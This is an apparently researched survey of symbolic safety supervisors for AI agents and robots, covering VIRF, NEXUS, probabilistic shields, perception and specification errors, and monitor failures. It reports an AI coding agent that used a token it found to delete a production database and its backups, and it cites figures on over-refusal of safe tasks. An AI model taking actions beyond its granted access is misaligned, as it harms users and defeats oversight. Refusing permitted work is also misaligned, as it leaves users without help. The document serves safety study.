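Early shielding experiments protected reinforcement-learning agents in small simulated worlds, such as the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues. Recent systems apply symbolic checks to language models that direct robots. SafeTap, by Rodríguez and Sánchez, corrects commands to a simulated four-legged robot. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VIRF, which checks kitchen plans and returns an explanation of any errors to the planner. In *NEXUS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the action model and the safety rules as it gains experience. SCLPlan, from *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025), is the only one of these four systems that has controlled a real robot.

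Their headline results look alike, but they measure different things:

| System | Who wrote the rules | What counted as a failure | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTap | the researchers | breaking a written rule, apparently one of the shield's own | simulation |
| VIRF | a language model drafted 92 and experts approved them; the researchers added 13 | an unsafe action, on tasks whose safety labels the researchers had revised | simulation |
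| NEXUS | GPT-4, mostly during practice | reaching a dangerous state in the simulator, if a language model also judged that the task had been carried out | simulation |
| SCLPlan | an engineer | not finishing the task | simulation and a real robot |

### Correcting a walking robot's commands

SafeTap encodes the robot's command and its surroundings as short strings of bits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits. Eight of these bits record which feet touch the ground now and next, two give the gait, four give a speed from 0 to 15, and the rest control turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery and any disturbance. The rules are short statements about these fields, such as that the speed may not exceed 3 on slippery ground, or that the robot may not jump when its battery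 level is below 2. Rodríguez and Sánchez chose not to synthesise a complete controller in this way, because a model of the ground and the robot's footing would be either too crude or too large to solve.

The simulations covered four kinds of robot, with 120 runs each and 1,000 steps per run. With the shield, the robots broke no rules. Without it, they broke a rule 495 times when they followed a human operator's commands and 560 times when a language model made the plans, or about once per thousand steps.

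The theorem behind the shield predicts zero violations. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe no standard of harm apart from the written rules, and their simulator generates terrain and obstacles that fit the shield's encoding. A single violation would have exposed a software fault, so finding none is useful evidence that the shield works as designed, but it can't show whether a speed of 3 is slow enough on ice.

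In another experiment, which comes closer to that question, the researchers gave the robots odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are" and counted 104 instability events among the unshielded robots. They give no count for the shielded robots, so we can't tell whether obeying the rules kept them upright. The shield reduced the robots' average speed from about 11 to 7 and intervened at an average rate of 7%. If that rate is a share of control steps, the shield made roughly ninety corrections for every violation the unshielded robots committed. Some of these corrections may have been necessary early interventions, but the experiment doesn't distinguish them from unnecessary ones.

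### Telling the planner what was wrong

VIRF, by Wu and colleagues, uses a formal ontology in place of PDDL. An ontology defines kinds of things and the relations between them, and it treats unrecorded facts as unknown, not false. VIRF runs a proposed plan on a copy of the scene description and, after each step, uses a logical reasoner to check whether anything now belongs to a class defined as unsafe. Suppose the plan is to heat soup by putting its pot in the microwave. Every step passes until the last, which switches the microwave on. Pots are recorded as metal, so the reasoner classifies the microwave as unsafe. VIRF reports the step, the rule and the facts responsible to the planner, which revises the plan so that the soup is first poured into a glass bowl.

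The researchers tested several versions on 210 simulated kitchen tasks, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner:

| Version | Hazardous plans | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Second language model as critic | 7.6% | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| All rules in the prompt, no check | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Check with a bare rejection | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
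| Check with reasons (full VIRF) | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |
| Check with reasons, drafted rules only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| Check with reasons, hand-written rules only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% |

Explaining why a plan was rejected makes the check more useful but doesn't change the rate of hazardous plans. When the check reports only that a plan is invalid, the planner often abandons a task it could have done safely.

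Much of the safety, however, comes from the rules themselves rather than from enforcing them. Adding the rules to the prompt cut hazardous plans from 11.9% to 0.9%, so the check prevented perhaps two more across 210 tasks. The 13 rules that the researchers wrote by hand accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The 92 drafted rules had almost no effect on their own, partly because many of them concern hazards the simulator can't reproduce. For instance, it has no raw meat, so a rule about contaminated knives never applies.

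The perfect score therefore depends on a few rules written by people who knew the benchmark well. Wu and colleagues had corrected its safety labels, reclassifying tasks such as microwaving a whole potato as unsafe, and a person had checked the description of every scene. Wu and colleagues say that the 13 rules express general common sense and aren't fitted to the tasks. This is plausible, but nobody has tried the same rules on another team's kitchens.

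With Qwen-72B, a weaker planner, VIRF still released hazardous plans 1.3% of the time. Its verifier had approved every plan it released, so the final judgement of which plans were hazardous must have used more than the verifier's verdict. With a model a tenth of that size, VIRF released no hazardous plans, but it refused 97.9% of the safe tasks and completed none of them.

### Writing the rules during practice

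If safety depends mostly on rules in a prompt, an attacker may be able to persuade the model to ignore them. Cui and colleagues tested this. In NEXUS, GPT-4 inspects each planned action and labels it safe, potentially risky or dangerous. For a dangerous action, it describes the risk in several ways and translates each description into several temporal-logic formulas, and a vote selects one formula. An order to pour coffee onto a laptop produced the rule that no liquid may ever be poured on the laptop. From then on, the planner abandons any sequence of actions that would break the rule. If a plan exists only when the rules are removed, the system refuses the task as unsafe.

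After 40 practice tasks, the researchers froze what NEXUS had learned and gave it 299 safe and 299 unsafe household tasks in a simulator. They compared it with five other planners, all using GPT-4 and all prompted to act safely:

| | NEXUS | Planners with safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks completed | 75.25% | 36–65% |
| Unsafe tasks carried out | 1.67% | 4–9% |
| Unsafe tasks carried out after a jailbreak | 0.67% | 12–25% |

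Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model ignore its safety training, raised the failure rate of every prompted planner but not that of NEXUS. Cui and colleagues attribute this to NEXUS checking the planned actions and not the user's instruction. This gap is better evidence for supervision than the small difference on ordinary tasks. The attacks were standard templates and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the gap may be smaller for newer models.

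This experiment has the most independent evaluation of the simulated ones, because the simulator checks for dangerous states defined in advance. But an unsafe task counted as carried out only if a language model also rated the execution as reasonable, so a run in which the robot reached the dangerous state in a muddled way might not have counted.

It is also unclear how much of the safety came from logic, because GPT-4 was inspecting the actions throughout. Before any practice, NEXUS carried out only 1% of the unsafe tasks, and practice mainly helped it complete more of the safe ones. The formulas turn GPT-4's warnings into permanent, binding rules, but a hazard that GPT-4 never detects does not become a rule.

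### The evidence from a real robot

SCLPlan addresses a more basic problem: language models propose impossible actions. An engineer describes the robot's actions in PDDL. At each step, a symbolic planner looks for a complete solution, and if it finds none, a language model proposes the next action. The system checks the proposed action's preconditions and, if one fails, tries to add steps to satisfy it.

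GPT-4o alone completed 61.9% of 134 text-based household tasks. The precondition check raised this to 97.0%, and the symbolic planner raised it to 98.5%. Even with the check, about 23% of the model's proposals were invalid, and the system repaired 70% of those. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini improved more, from 35.1% to 99.3% with both additions.

Byrd and colleagues then ran the system on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. The system completed all ten tasks, compared with five for the language model alone and three for the symbolic planner alone. In one task, the robot had to fetch a bag from a person who would hand it over only in return for a drink. A language model could handle that exchange, which no engineer could have written into the action model.

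Ten tasks is a very small sample, and the pattern of results suggests that chance played a part. The language model with only the precondition check completed seven tasks, and the unaided language model completed all three that it failed. Byrd and colleagues report a single outcome for each task and method, so repeating the tests might well give different totals.

The experiment also measured success without recording whether the Spot did anything dangerous, and SCLPlan prevents precondition violations rather than safety violations. None of the four systems therefore shows that a symbolic supervisor reduces harm by a physical robot. They do show that such a check can run on a physical robot without hindering it, and that in simulation it stops most of the dangers that someone has specified.

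### Proving the network safe in advance

Engineers could instead try to prove, before deployment, that the neural policy never needs correcting. Write π(*s*) for the action that the network chooses in state *s*, and *f*(*s*, *a*) as before for the states that may follow. The states the policy can reach are then:

```
R₀   = the possible starting states
Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ together with every state in f(s, π(s)), for each s in Rᵢ
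```

The policy is safe if it never reaches a state that breaks the rule. The network has already fixed the agent's choices, so there is no game to solve. For the database agent, a program could follow every case in a few steps. With many variables or continuous quantities, it can't visit the states one by one, so it has to reason about what the network does across whole regions of states.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) groups together all states that agree on a few chosen conditions. For example, states with 3.1 GB and 3.9 GB free agree on whether at least 3 GB is free. For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the first contains any state where the network picks an action that leads into the second. The network's weights enter this calculation as constraints. If no chain of groups connects a starting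 state to a violation, the policy is safe from every starting state. A chain may be a false alarm, because the state that one step reaches may differ from the state in the same group where the next step begins. In that case, the engineers need finer conditions.

These calculations need far more computation as networks grow, so they suit small trained controllers but are far from feasible for large language models. Testing scales better to large networks. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) describes an automatic search for states where a policy does badly although a better course of action exists. Such tests can find faults in a network that is too large to verify, but they can't prove that none remain.

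A safety proof may fail for some situations but still succeed for most. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use this for robot navigation in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Before deployment, they divide the network's possible inputs into regions and try to prove that it behaves safely in each. While the robot runs, the shield is active only when the current input is in a region where they couldn't prove this.

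The benefit depends on how slow the shield is. SafeTap's shield takes far less time than the language model's translation, so switching it off would save almost nothing. Skipping VIRF's reasoner would save one to two seconds per step, but its planner is a large language model, which nobody can verify in this way. The combination therefore suits small networks with slow shields. It also gives up some of the independence that makes supervisors attractive, because the regions are verified for only one set of weights. Engineers have to verify the network again after any retraining, whereas a shield that checks every action needs no change.

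## How does the supervisor know what state the world is in?

A shield doesn't need to change when engineers retrain the neural policy, but it still depends on whatever sets its symbols, such as `backup-fresh`, to true or false. SafeTap and VIRF largely avoid this problem by working in simulation. A deployed supervisor has to get its facts from databases, tools, cameras or text, and any of these can give it wrong information.

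### Where the symbols come from

For the database agent, the supervisor can run an ordinary query to check whether the table exists and how much space is free. The answer is exact at the moment of the query. Whether a fresh backup exists is less certain, because the supervisor relies on the backup tool's report that the copy succeeded. If the rule also allowed deletion with the owner's consent, a language model would have to read the owner's emails and judge whether "fine by me once the audit is done" amounts to consent.

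Robots mostly depend on cameras and a vision model that turns each image into facts. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), which builds a planner's starting state from images, identified objects very reliably but the relations between them much less reliably. This is a problem for a supervisor because many safety rules concern relations, such as a knife lying within a child's reach.

When a network supplies the symbols, the supervisor can guarantee that an action is safe only if the network has read the state correctly, and no theorem establishes that it has. The network may attach the wrong meaning to a symbol and still make decisions that look right. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. The system may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops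 in both cases. The error would not affect the car's braking, but an emergency vehicle that reused the labels could fail to stop for a pedestrian, because it is allowed to cross red lights.

### How reading errors add up

Suppose a rule depends on five symbols, and a network reads each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, so the supervisor has at least one symbol wrong about one time in ten. With 20 symbols, the chance that all are right falls to 67%.

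A wrong record doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. But the supervisor can permit an unsafe action if the detector mistakes a stale backup for a fresh one, and can refuse a safe action if the detector makes the opposite mistake. Engineers need the rate of each error, because a detector with 98% accuracy could be making only the first, more dangerous mistake.

Errors in different symbols are often not independent, because they share a cause. Glare can spoil every fact that a camera supplies, and one misleading sentence in an email can corrupt several symbols. Shared causes hardly affect the calculation above, since the chance that all five symbols are right stays between 90% and 98% whatever the correlation. They matter far more when engineers rely on a second reading to catch errors in the first. If two detectors each miss a person 2% of the time, both miss the same person once in 2,500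 cases when their errors are independent, but once in 50 when the same fog causes every miss.

Language models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten model-based judges to pick the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.21, which reduces the statistical information from *n* = 10 judges to that of about 3.5 independent ones:

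*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, chose correctly 91–93% of the time but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority verdict of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

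It is unclear how much taking the second model from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between models from different companies as between models from the same one. They got more independent evidence by mixing leading models with small open ones.

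### Weighting actions by their probability of being safe

A supervisor that rounds every reading to true or false treats a 51% reading like a 99% one. Probabilistic logic shields, which Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probabilities. The shield doesn't veto actions but changes how often the policy picks them:

```
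π⁺(a | s)     = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s)

P_π(safe | s) = the sum of P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) over all actions a
```

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network picks action *a* in state *s*, and π⁺ is the corrected probability. The denominator is the policy's overall chance of acting safely, and dividing by it makes the corrected probabilities add up to 1.

The term P(safe | *s*, *a*) comes from a program in ProbLog, a logic language whose facts carry probabilities. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a network estimates a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle in front of a car, and a rule gives a 0.9 probability of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. For simplicity, suppose the policy chooses equally between accelerating and braking, and braking is always safe. The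 policy's overall probability of acting safely is then 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64, and the shield cuts the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.28) / 0.64 ≈ 0.22.

The car still accelerates about one time in five, although accelerating has a 72% chance of causing a crash. Yang and colleagues prove that the corrected policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the ProbLog program, but the formula puts no upper limit on the remaining risk.

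The experiments used three simple games, with sensors that were more than 99% accurate. During training, the method broke the safety rules 24.5% less often than a shield that rounded the sensor readings, which the paper presents as evidence that rounding is harmful. But the gap was 25.7% with perfect sensors, where rounding loses nothing, so most of the advantage probably comes from how the policy learns through the shield.

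The basic version checks only the next action. When Yang and colleagues extended the program to four steps, one evaluation took 27 seconds instead of 0.01. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid this slowdown by training a network to estimate the chance that a whole stretch of behaviour, such as driving to the next junction, stays safe. The network is one more learned component, and their tests assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they don't show how the method performs when states are misread.

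ProbLog also treats its basic facts as independent unless a rule links them. Suppose the supervisor has established that a backup is on one of two discs, but not which one. If it gives each disc a probability of 0.5, independence implies a 25% chance that there is no backup. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model which assumes independent symbols cannot represent uncertainty over certain combinations of them. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modelling choice, and that other methods represent the links between symbols directly.

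### Separating interpretation from rules

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProbLog to check a chatbot's answers. A language model receives the user's request, a draft answer and one question at a time, such as whether the request seeks harmful instructions. PL-Guard rescales the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as its next word so that they add up to 1. ProbLog then applies the rules, such as that an answer is unsafe if the request concerns weapons and the answer gives usable details. If any such rule has a probability above 0.5, the chatbot has to refuse or rewrite.

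The test used 450 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. The same model, Phi-3, wrote the answers and did the checking, and a different language model scored the results:

| Version | Harmful requests answered (of 200) | Harmless requests refused or limited (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 | 5 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 | 83 |
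| Language model as judge | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

PL-Guard made more errors in total than the judge, 37 against 25, but far fewer serious ones. It also lets an engineer trace an error to its source. In one case, a user asked for another person's official record. The language model estimated a 0.060 probability that the request was harmful and a 0.107 probability that the answer was. ProbLog multiplied these to get 0.006, so PL-Guard allowed the answer. ProbLog had applied the rules correctly, but to poor estimates from the language model. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding symbols for other people's records and for the user's authorisation. They also concede that the answer was arguably safe, since it directed the user to the appropriate government office.

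Multiplying the scores assumes that the facts are independent. If two facts each score 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the draft passes. But harmful requests tend to draw harmful answers, and if the two always occurred together, their joint probability would be 0.7 and PL-Guard should step in. The scores aren't calibrated either, so a score of 0.7 needn't mean that the model is right 70% of the time.

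### Recording and measuring doubt

The robot design by Wickramarachchi and colleagues stores each fact with its source and confidence. In their example, the screw's thread size comes from a vision model with confidence 0.70, and the hole's comes from the design file with confidence 1.00. A planner can then require better evidence before acting on a doubtful fact, and an engineer can see when two facts come from the same vision model and may share an error. But when the planner in the example checks whether the screw fits the hole, the result is just "True", without the 0.70, so the recorded confidence doesn't help with this final check.

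A network's confidence is only its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) measure the errors instead. They run the perception network on labelled examples, count how often it gives each reading in each true state, and put a confidence interval around each rate. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe enough under every belief about the current state that fits these intervals.

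Their worked example can be retold with the database. Suppose the supervisor puts the chance that a backup is usable at somewhere between 40% and 60%. An integrity test passes 70–90% of usable backups and 20–40% of unusable ones, and this backup passes. By Bayes' rule, the lowest probability that it is usable is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If the safety threshold is 60%, the shield refuses the deletion, because it goes by the lowest value.

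This restores a guarantee, but only a statistical one. The intervals contain the true error rates with a probability that the engineer chooses in advance, and when they do, every action the shield allows meets the threshold. The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change enough to push the error rates outside the intervals, as when a camera tested by day is used at dusk. The guaranteed version also needs too much computation for the largest of the test problems. Caution can also leave the shield with no action it can allow, as sometimes happens in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), where the perception system returns a set of possible states.

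### Looking before planning

When a robot can't tell which state the world is in, it can sometimes choose a plan that works in all the likely ones. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) uses a vision model that outputs "null" when an image doesn't show whether a fact holds, and treats that output as a probability of 0.5. The system collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen level, then looks for one plan that succeeds in all of them. If a bowl may be inside a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is there.

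In simulated homes, this method completed 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium ones and 66.7% of hard ones. The same vision model with plain true-or-false answers completed 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%. The method can still fail when the vision model misreads a scene with high confidence, because the set of possible states may then leave out the true one.

A robot can also gather evidence before it plans. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* by Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), a vision-language model chooses where to look, but its output alone can't establish where an object is. A separate program records that an apple is in the fridge only if several viewpoints support this or the robot has successfully interacted with the apple. A second stage then plans in PDDL from the recorded facts. Across three model sizes, the system completed 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one household simulator and 90.3–97.8%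 in another.

Errors in reading the state caused most of the remaining failures, affecting 2.3% of tasks in the first simulator and 4.5% in the second. In a typical case, a fork blended into the tabletop. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee, because a plan valid in the model is valid in the simulator only if the robot has identified the objects correctly.

Their robot looks only for facts that the goal requires. A safety supervisor would also have to look for hazards, and missing a hazard is worse than missing a fork that the goal requires. The plan fails without the fork, but PDDL treats any fact missing from its record as false, so a supervisor that misses a child will plan as if no child is there.

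### Facts that go out of date

A fact can also stop being true between the supervisor's check and the agent's action. Suppose the supervisor correctly confirms that a table's backup is up to date, but another program writes to the table just before the agent deletes the table. The new data are lost because the backup doesn't contain them.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied this with 16 operations, such as granting a role or deleting a file, on a real PostgreSQL database. Another program changed the data between the agent's read and its write. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others were harmless, such as an update to an audit field. With no check, 45.5% of all actions were unsafe. A separate check just before the write did no better when the data changed between the check and the write.

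The remedy is to make the check part of the write itself, so that nothing can happen in between. Zheng and colleagues compared three conditions for such a check. None of them let through an unsafe write of the kinds that the operations' safety conditions covered, but they differed in other ways:

| What must hold at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Uncovered hazards that got through (of 5) |
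|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | 100% | 2 |
| This record has not changed | 80% | 2 |
| The action's safety conditions still hold | 0% | 5 |

Rechecking the safety conditions is the most precise method, but it protects only against dangers someone has written down. The cruder checks stopped three of the five hazards that the written conditions didn't cover, because they react to any change in the record.

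The second method also needs a reliable version number for the record. When the language model supplied the number from memory, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, because a wrong number sometimes matched the record's new version. No decisions ended in an unsafe write when the surrounding software kept the number.

The check initially missed the hazard of a file due for deletion gaining a new reference in another table. Zheng and colleagues added this condition to the check, which then blocked the deletion if the reference was already saved. If another program was still saving the reference, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. The unsafe deletions stopped only when both programs had to acquire the same lock first.

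A robot can't lock its surroundings in this way. A child can step into its path after the last camera image, so the supervisor's action model has to account for such movement.

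## How do mistakes enter a hand-written action model?

The supervisor predicts the next state from preconditions and effects that a person wrote, and judges that state by a rule that a person wrote, so it can be wrong even when it reads every current fact correctly. People get numbers wrong, misread documentation and leave things out. The model will omit a child, for example, if nobody thought to include one. If the model overstates the agent's abilities or understates the hazards around it, the supervisor allows unsafe actions, while the opposite errors make it refuse safe ones.

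### What each error does to the verdict

The database agent can illustrate all the common errors:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | `backup` needs no free space | False permission: the shield allows an import first, counting on a later backup that won't fit |
| Precondition too strict | `backup` needs 5 GB | False refusal |
| Missing harmful effect | `write-to-table` leaves the backup fresh | False permission |
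| Missing helpful effect | `delete-table` frees no space | False refusal: the later import seems not to fit |
| Unmodelled outside event | no scheduled job | False permission: nothing in the model can delete the table, so the rule never blocks anything |
| Abstraction too coarse | `backup-fresh` covers a backup on any disc | Either |
| Wrong specification | `sometime-before` in place of `always` | Either (here, false permission) |

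An overly strict precondition on `backup` makes the shield more cautious because it takes an option away from the agent, but an overly strict precondition on an outside event, such as the scheduled job, makes the environment seem safer than it is. If the author writes that the job runs after three actions when it really runs after two, the shield lets the agent wait twice because, according to the model, there is still time for a backup.

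An abstraction is too coarse when one symbol covers situations that call for different verdicts. For example, `backup-fresh` is true whether the backup is on another machine or on the same disc as the table, but only the backup on another machine would survive a failure of that disc. A model written with the remote backup in mind will permit too much, and one written for the worst case will refuse too much.

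### Two conventions that hide omissions

PDDL's two conventions, that an unstated fact is false and an unmentioned one doesn't change, make omissions easy to commit and hard to see. Both are built into the usual definitions, which Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, give for a state *s* that is simply the set of true facts:

```
a is possible in s if   prec⁺(a) ⊆ s  and  prec⁻(a) ∩ s = ∅
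the next state is       s′ = (s \ eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a)
```

The sets prec⁺ and prec⁻ contain the facts that must be true and false, respectively, before the action, and eff⁺ and eff⁻ contain the facts that the action makes true and false. A fact is either in *s* or not, so there is no way to record that its truth is unknown. Every fact in *s* that is not in eff⁻ carries over to *s*′, and eff⁻ can legally be empty, so a file with a forgotten effect loads and runs just as a complete one does.

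Modelers can make a missing fact less dangerous by naming the safe condition instead of the hazard. A missing entry permits movement if the robot may move unless `child-nearby` is true, but blocks it if the robot may move only when `area-clear` is true. This does not help with a forgotten effect, because a safe condition stays true in the model after an action that ends it unless the modeler specifies that effect.

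### Breaking the database model twice

Suppose the author forgets that writing to the table makes an existing backup stale:

```
(:action write-to-table
  :precondition (table-exists)
  :effect (increase (actions-done) 1))
```

The agent backs up, then writes, and then the job deletes the table:

| Event | Supervisor's record | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | table exists, backup fresh | the same |
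| Write | table exists, backup fresh | the backup lacks the new data |
| Deletion | table gone, backup fresh, rule holds | the new data are lost |

The log shows that every precondition held and every predicted state obeyed the rule. The shield's theorem is still correct, because it assumes a complete model.

The faulty shield also appears to work correctly. It still blocks the agent from importing first, and if the agent writes first, it still requires a backup next. Only its decision about writing after a backup has changed.

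Now suppose the author includes that effect but wrongly states that a backup needs 5 GB. Only 4 GB is free at the start, and nothing frees any space until the job has deleted the table, so the model has no way to make a backup in time. The removal procedure discards every state in which the deletion is due, then every state one action after the start, and then the start itself. The shield then allows no action, although one would work in the real database. The engineer discovers this before the agent acts, and the wrong number is probably not hard to find.

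### Why false permissions stay hidden

A false refusal usually leaves someone with an unfinished task and a reason to complain. An engineer can then find the failed check in the log and compare it with the facts. Some false refusals go unnoticed, for instance when the agent finds another route or the user gives up.

A false permission produces the same log entry as a correct one. It often does no harm, because the missing effect matters only if the agent writes data between the backup and the deletion. That may not happen for months, and people rarely investigate an approval that caused no trouble.

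Maintenance can make the imbalance worse. Engineers who hear mostly about refusals will mostly loosen the model, and each loosening may remove a false refusal or add a false permission. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article on software security, describes a similar pressure in program verification. When a proof fails shortly before a release, an organisation can fix the code or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. The weakening is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement, so the article recommends giving specification changes the same review as code changes.

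Volunteers verifying the standard library of the Rust programming language have met the same two kinds of error. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (2025) notes that an incorrect specification may be either impossible or trivially easy to verify. An impossible proof makes people look for the mistake, which they have little reason to do when the proof is easy.

### How often people get specifications wrong

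Some of the best measurements concern temporal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short English statements into formulas. The students had taken classes on the logic, and all 29 researchers had met it before. The students got 47% of the translations wrong and the researchers 28%. When reading formulas, the students made errors 23–24% of the time and the researchers 15%.

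The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", either at the front of a formula or inside it. In standard temporal logic, a formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first state. If the database rule lacked "always", it would require only that the table or a fresh backup exist at the start. The table does exist then, so a supervisor would treat the rule as permanently satisfied and allow every later action.

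Some students also assumed that a variable keeps its value unless the formula says otherwise. This is true of effects in PDDL but not of temporal logic, where "eventually the backup is fresh" allows the backup to go stale a moment later. Anyone writing a supervisor has to use both notations and switch assumptions between them.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether a second person could catch such mistakes by reading the rules. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win, or whether it allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid"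 every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants did worst on the cases that matter most for safety. Although they usually judged valid specifications correctly, they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stop once they find one good plan, when they need to consider all the bad ones. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

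The game was new to everyone and the participants had no software to help them, so professional reviewers who know their system may do better. The database rule is also much shorter than the specifications in the experiment, which had 17–49 symbols. But the result counts against the claim that a rule is easy to check because people can read it. Siu and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic is interpretable in this way, none of which had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

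Figures for action models are scarcer. In a user test reported in *MyPDDL* (Strobel and Kirsch, 2020), people who had syntax highlighting found 36% more errors in a faulty PDDL file than people without it, which suggests that people miss many errors when they read plain text.

### Specification failures in real software

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete`, a command of the hosting provider Railway that deletes a storage volume. No symbolic supervisor was in place, but the incident shows how much someone writing an action model would have needed to know to model this one command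 correctly.

Railway's *Backups* mentions one effect of deleting a volume in a list of caveats at the end: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Someone writing the action model who hadn't read that far would have left this effect out. PDDL assumes that an action changes only what its effects list, so the backups would still have existed in the model after the deletion. A supervisor with the database rule would then have allowed the deletion whenever a fresh backup existed.

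The command's effect also depended on the interface used. Deletions from Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours, and users could undo them until then, but deletions through the API were immediate. Earlier the same month, a customer who had deleted the wrong volume through the API asked for help in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the documented recovery period applied only to the dashboard. A model with a single `delete-volume` action could not have expressed this difference.

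The possible actions were also unclear. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder of PocketOS as saying that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could delete volumes. An action model based on that belief would have had no action for deleting volumes.

According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway later recovered the data and changed its programming interface so that deletions now wait 48 hours there too. An action model that correctly described the old behaviour would now be wrong. This error would make the model too cautious, but a provider could also shorten a recovery period, and a previously correct model would then give false permissions without anyone having edited it.

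Formal verification has similar failures, because a proof also depends on its specification. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for automated proof. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check, yet the software contained defects. One was in an encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Tests with published answers passed for that version but failed for the larger ones, exposing the fault.

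In another module, for the remote-login protocol SSH, the agent swapped two fields when calculating the session keys. The proofs and the opening handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed when the module connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Philipp describes the encoder as a correct proof of a wrong specification. In both modules, however, the prover had checked only for run-time errors such as overflow, so the specification largely left out what the code was supposed to compute.

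A proof can also leave out some of the ways others will use the software. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem that proves that open-source libraries don't crash. OSS-Verify takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed arbitrary data to a library, usually through one fixed sequence of calls. Lim and colleagues constructed a library whose harness opens a file-like object, reads from it once and closes it. The proof succeeds for every input up to 64 MB. But if a program makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte object, the second read goes 16 bytes too far, because the library checks the request against the object's total size instead of the 24 bytes that remain.

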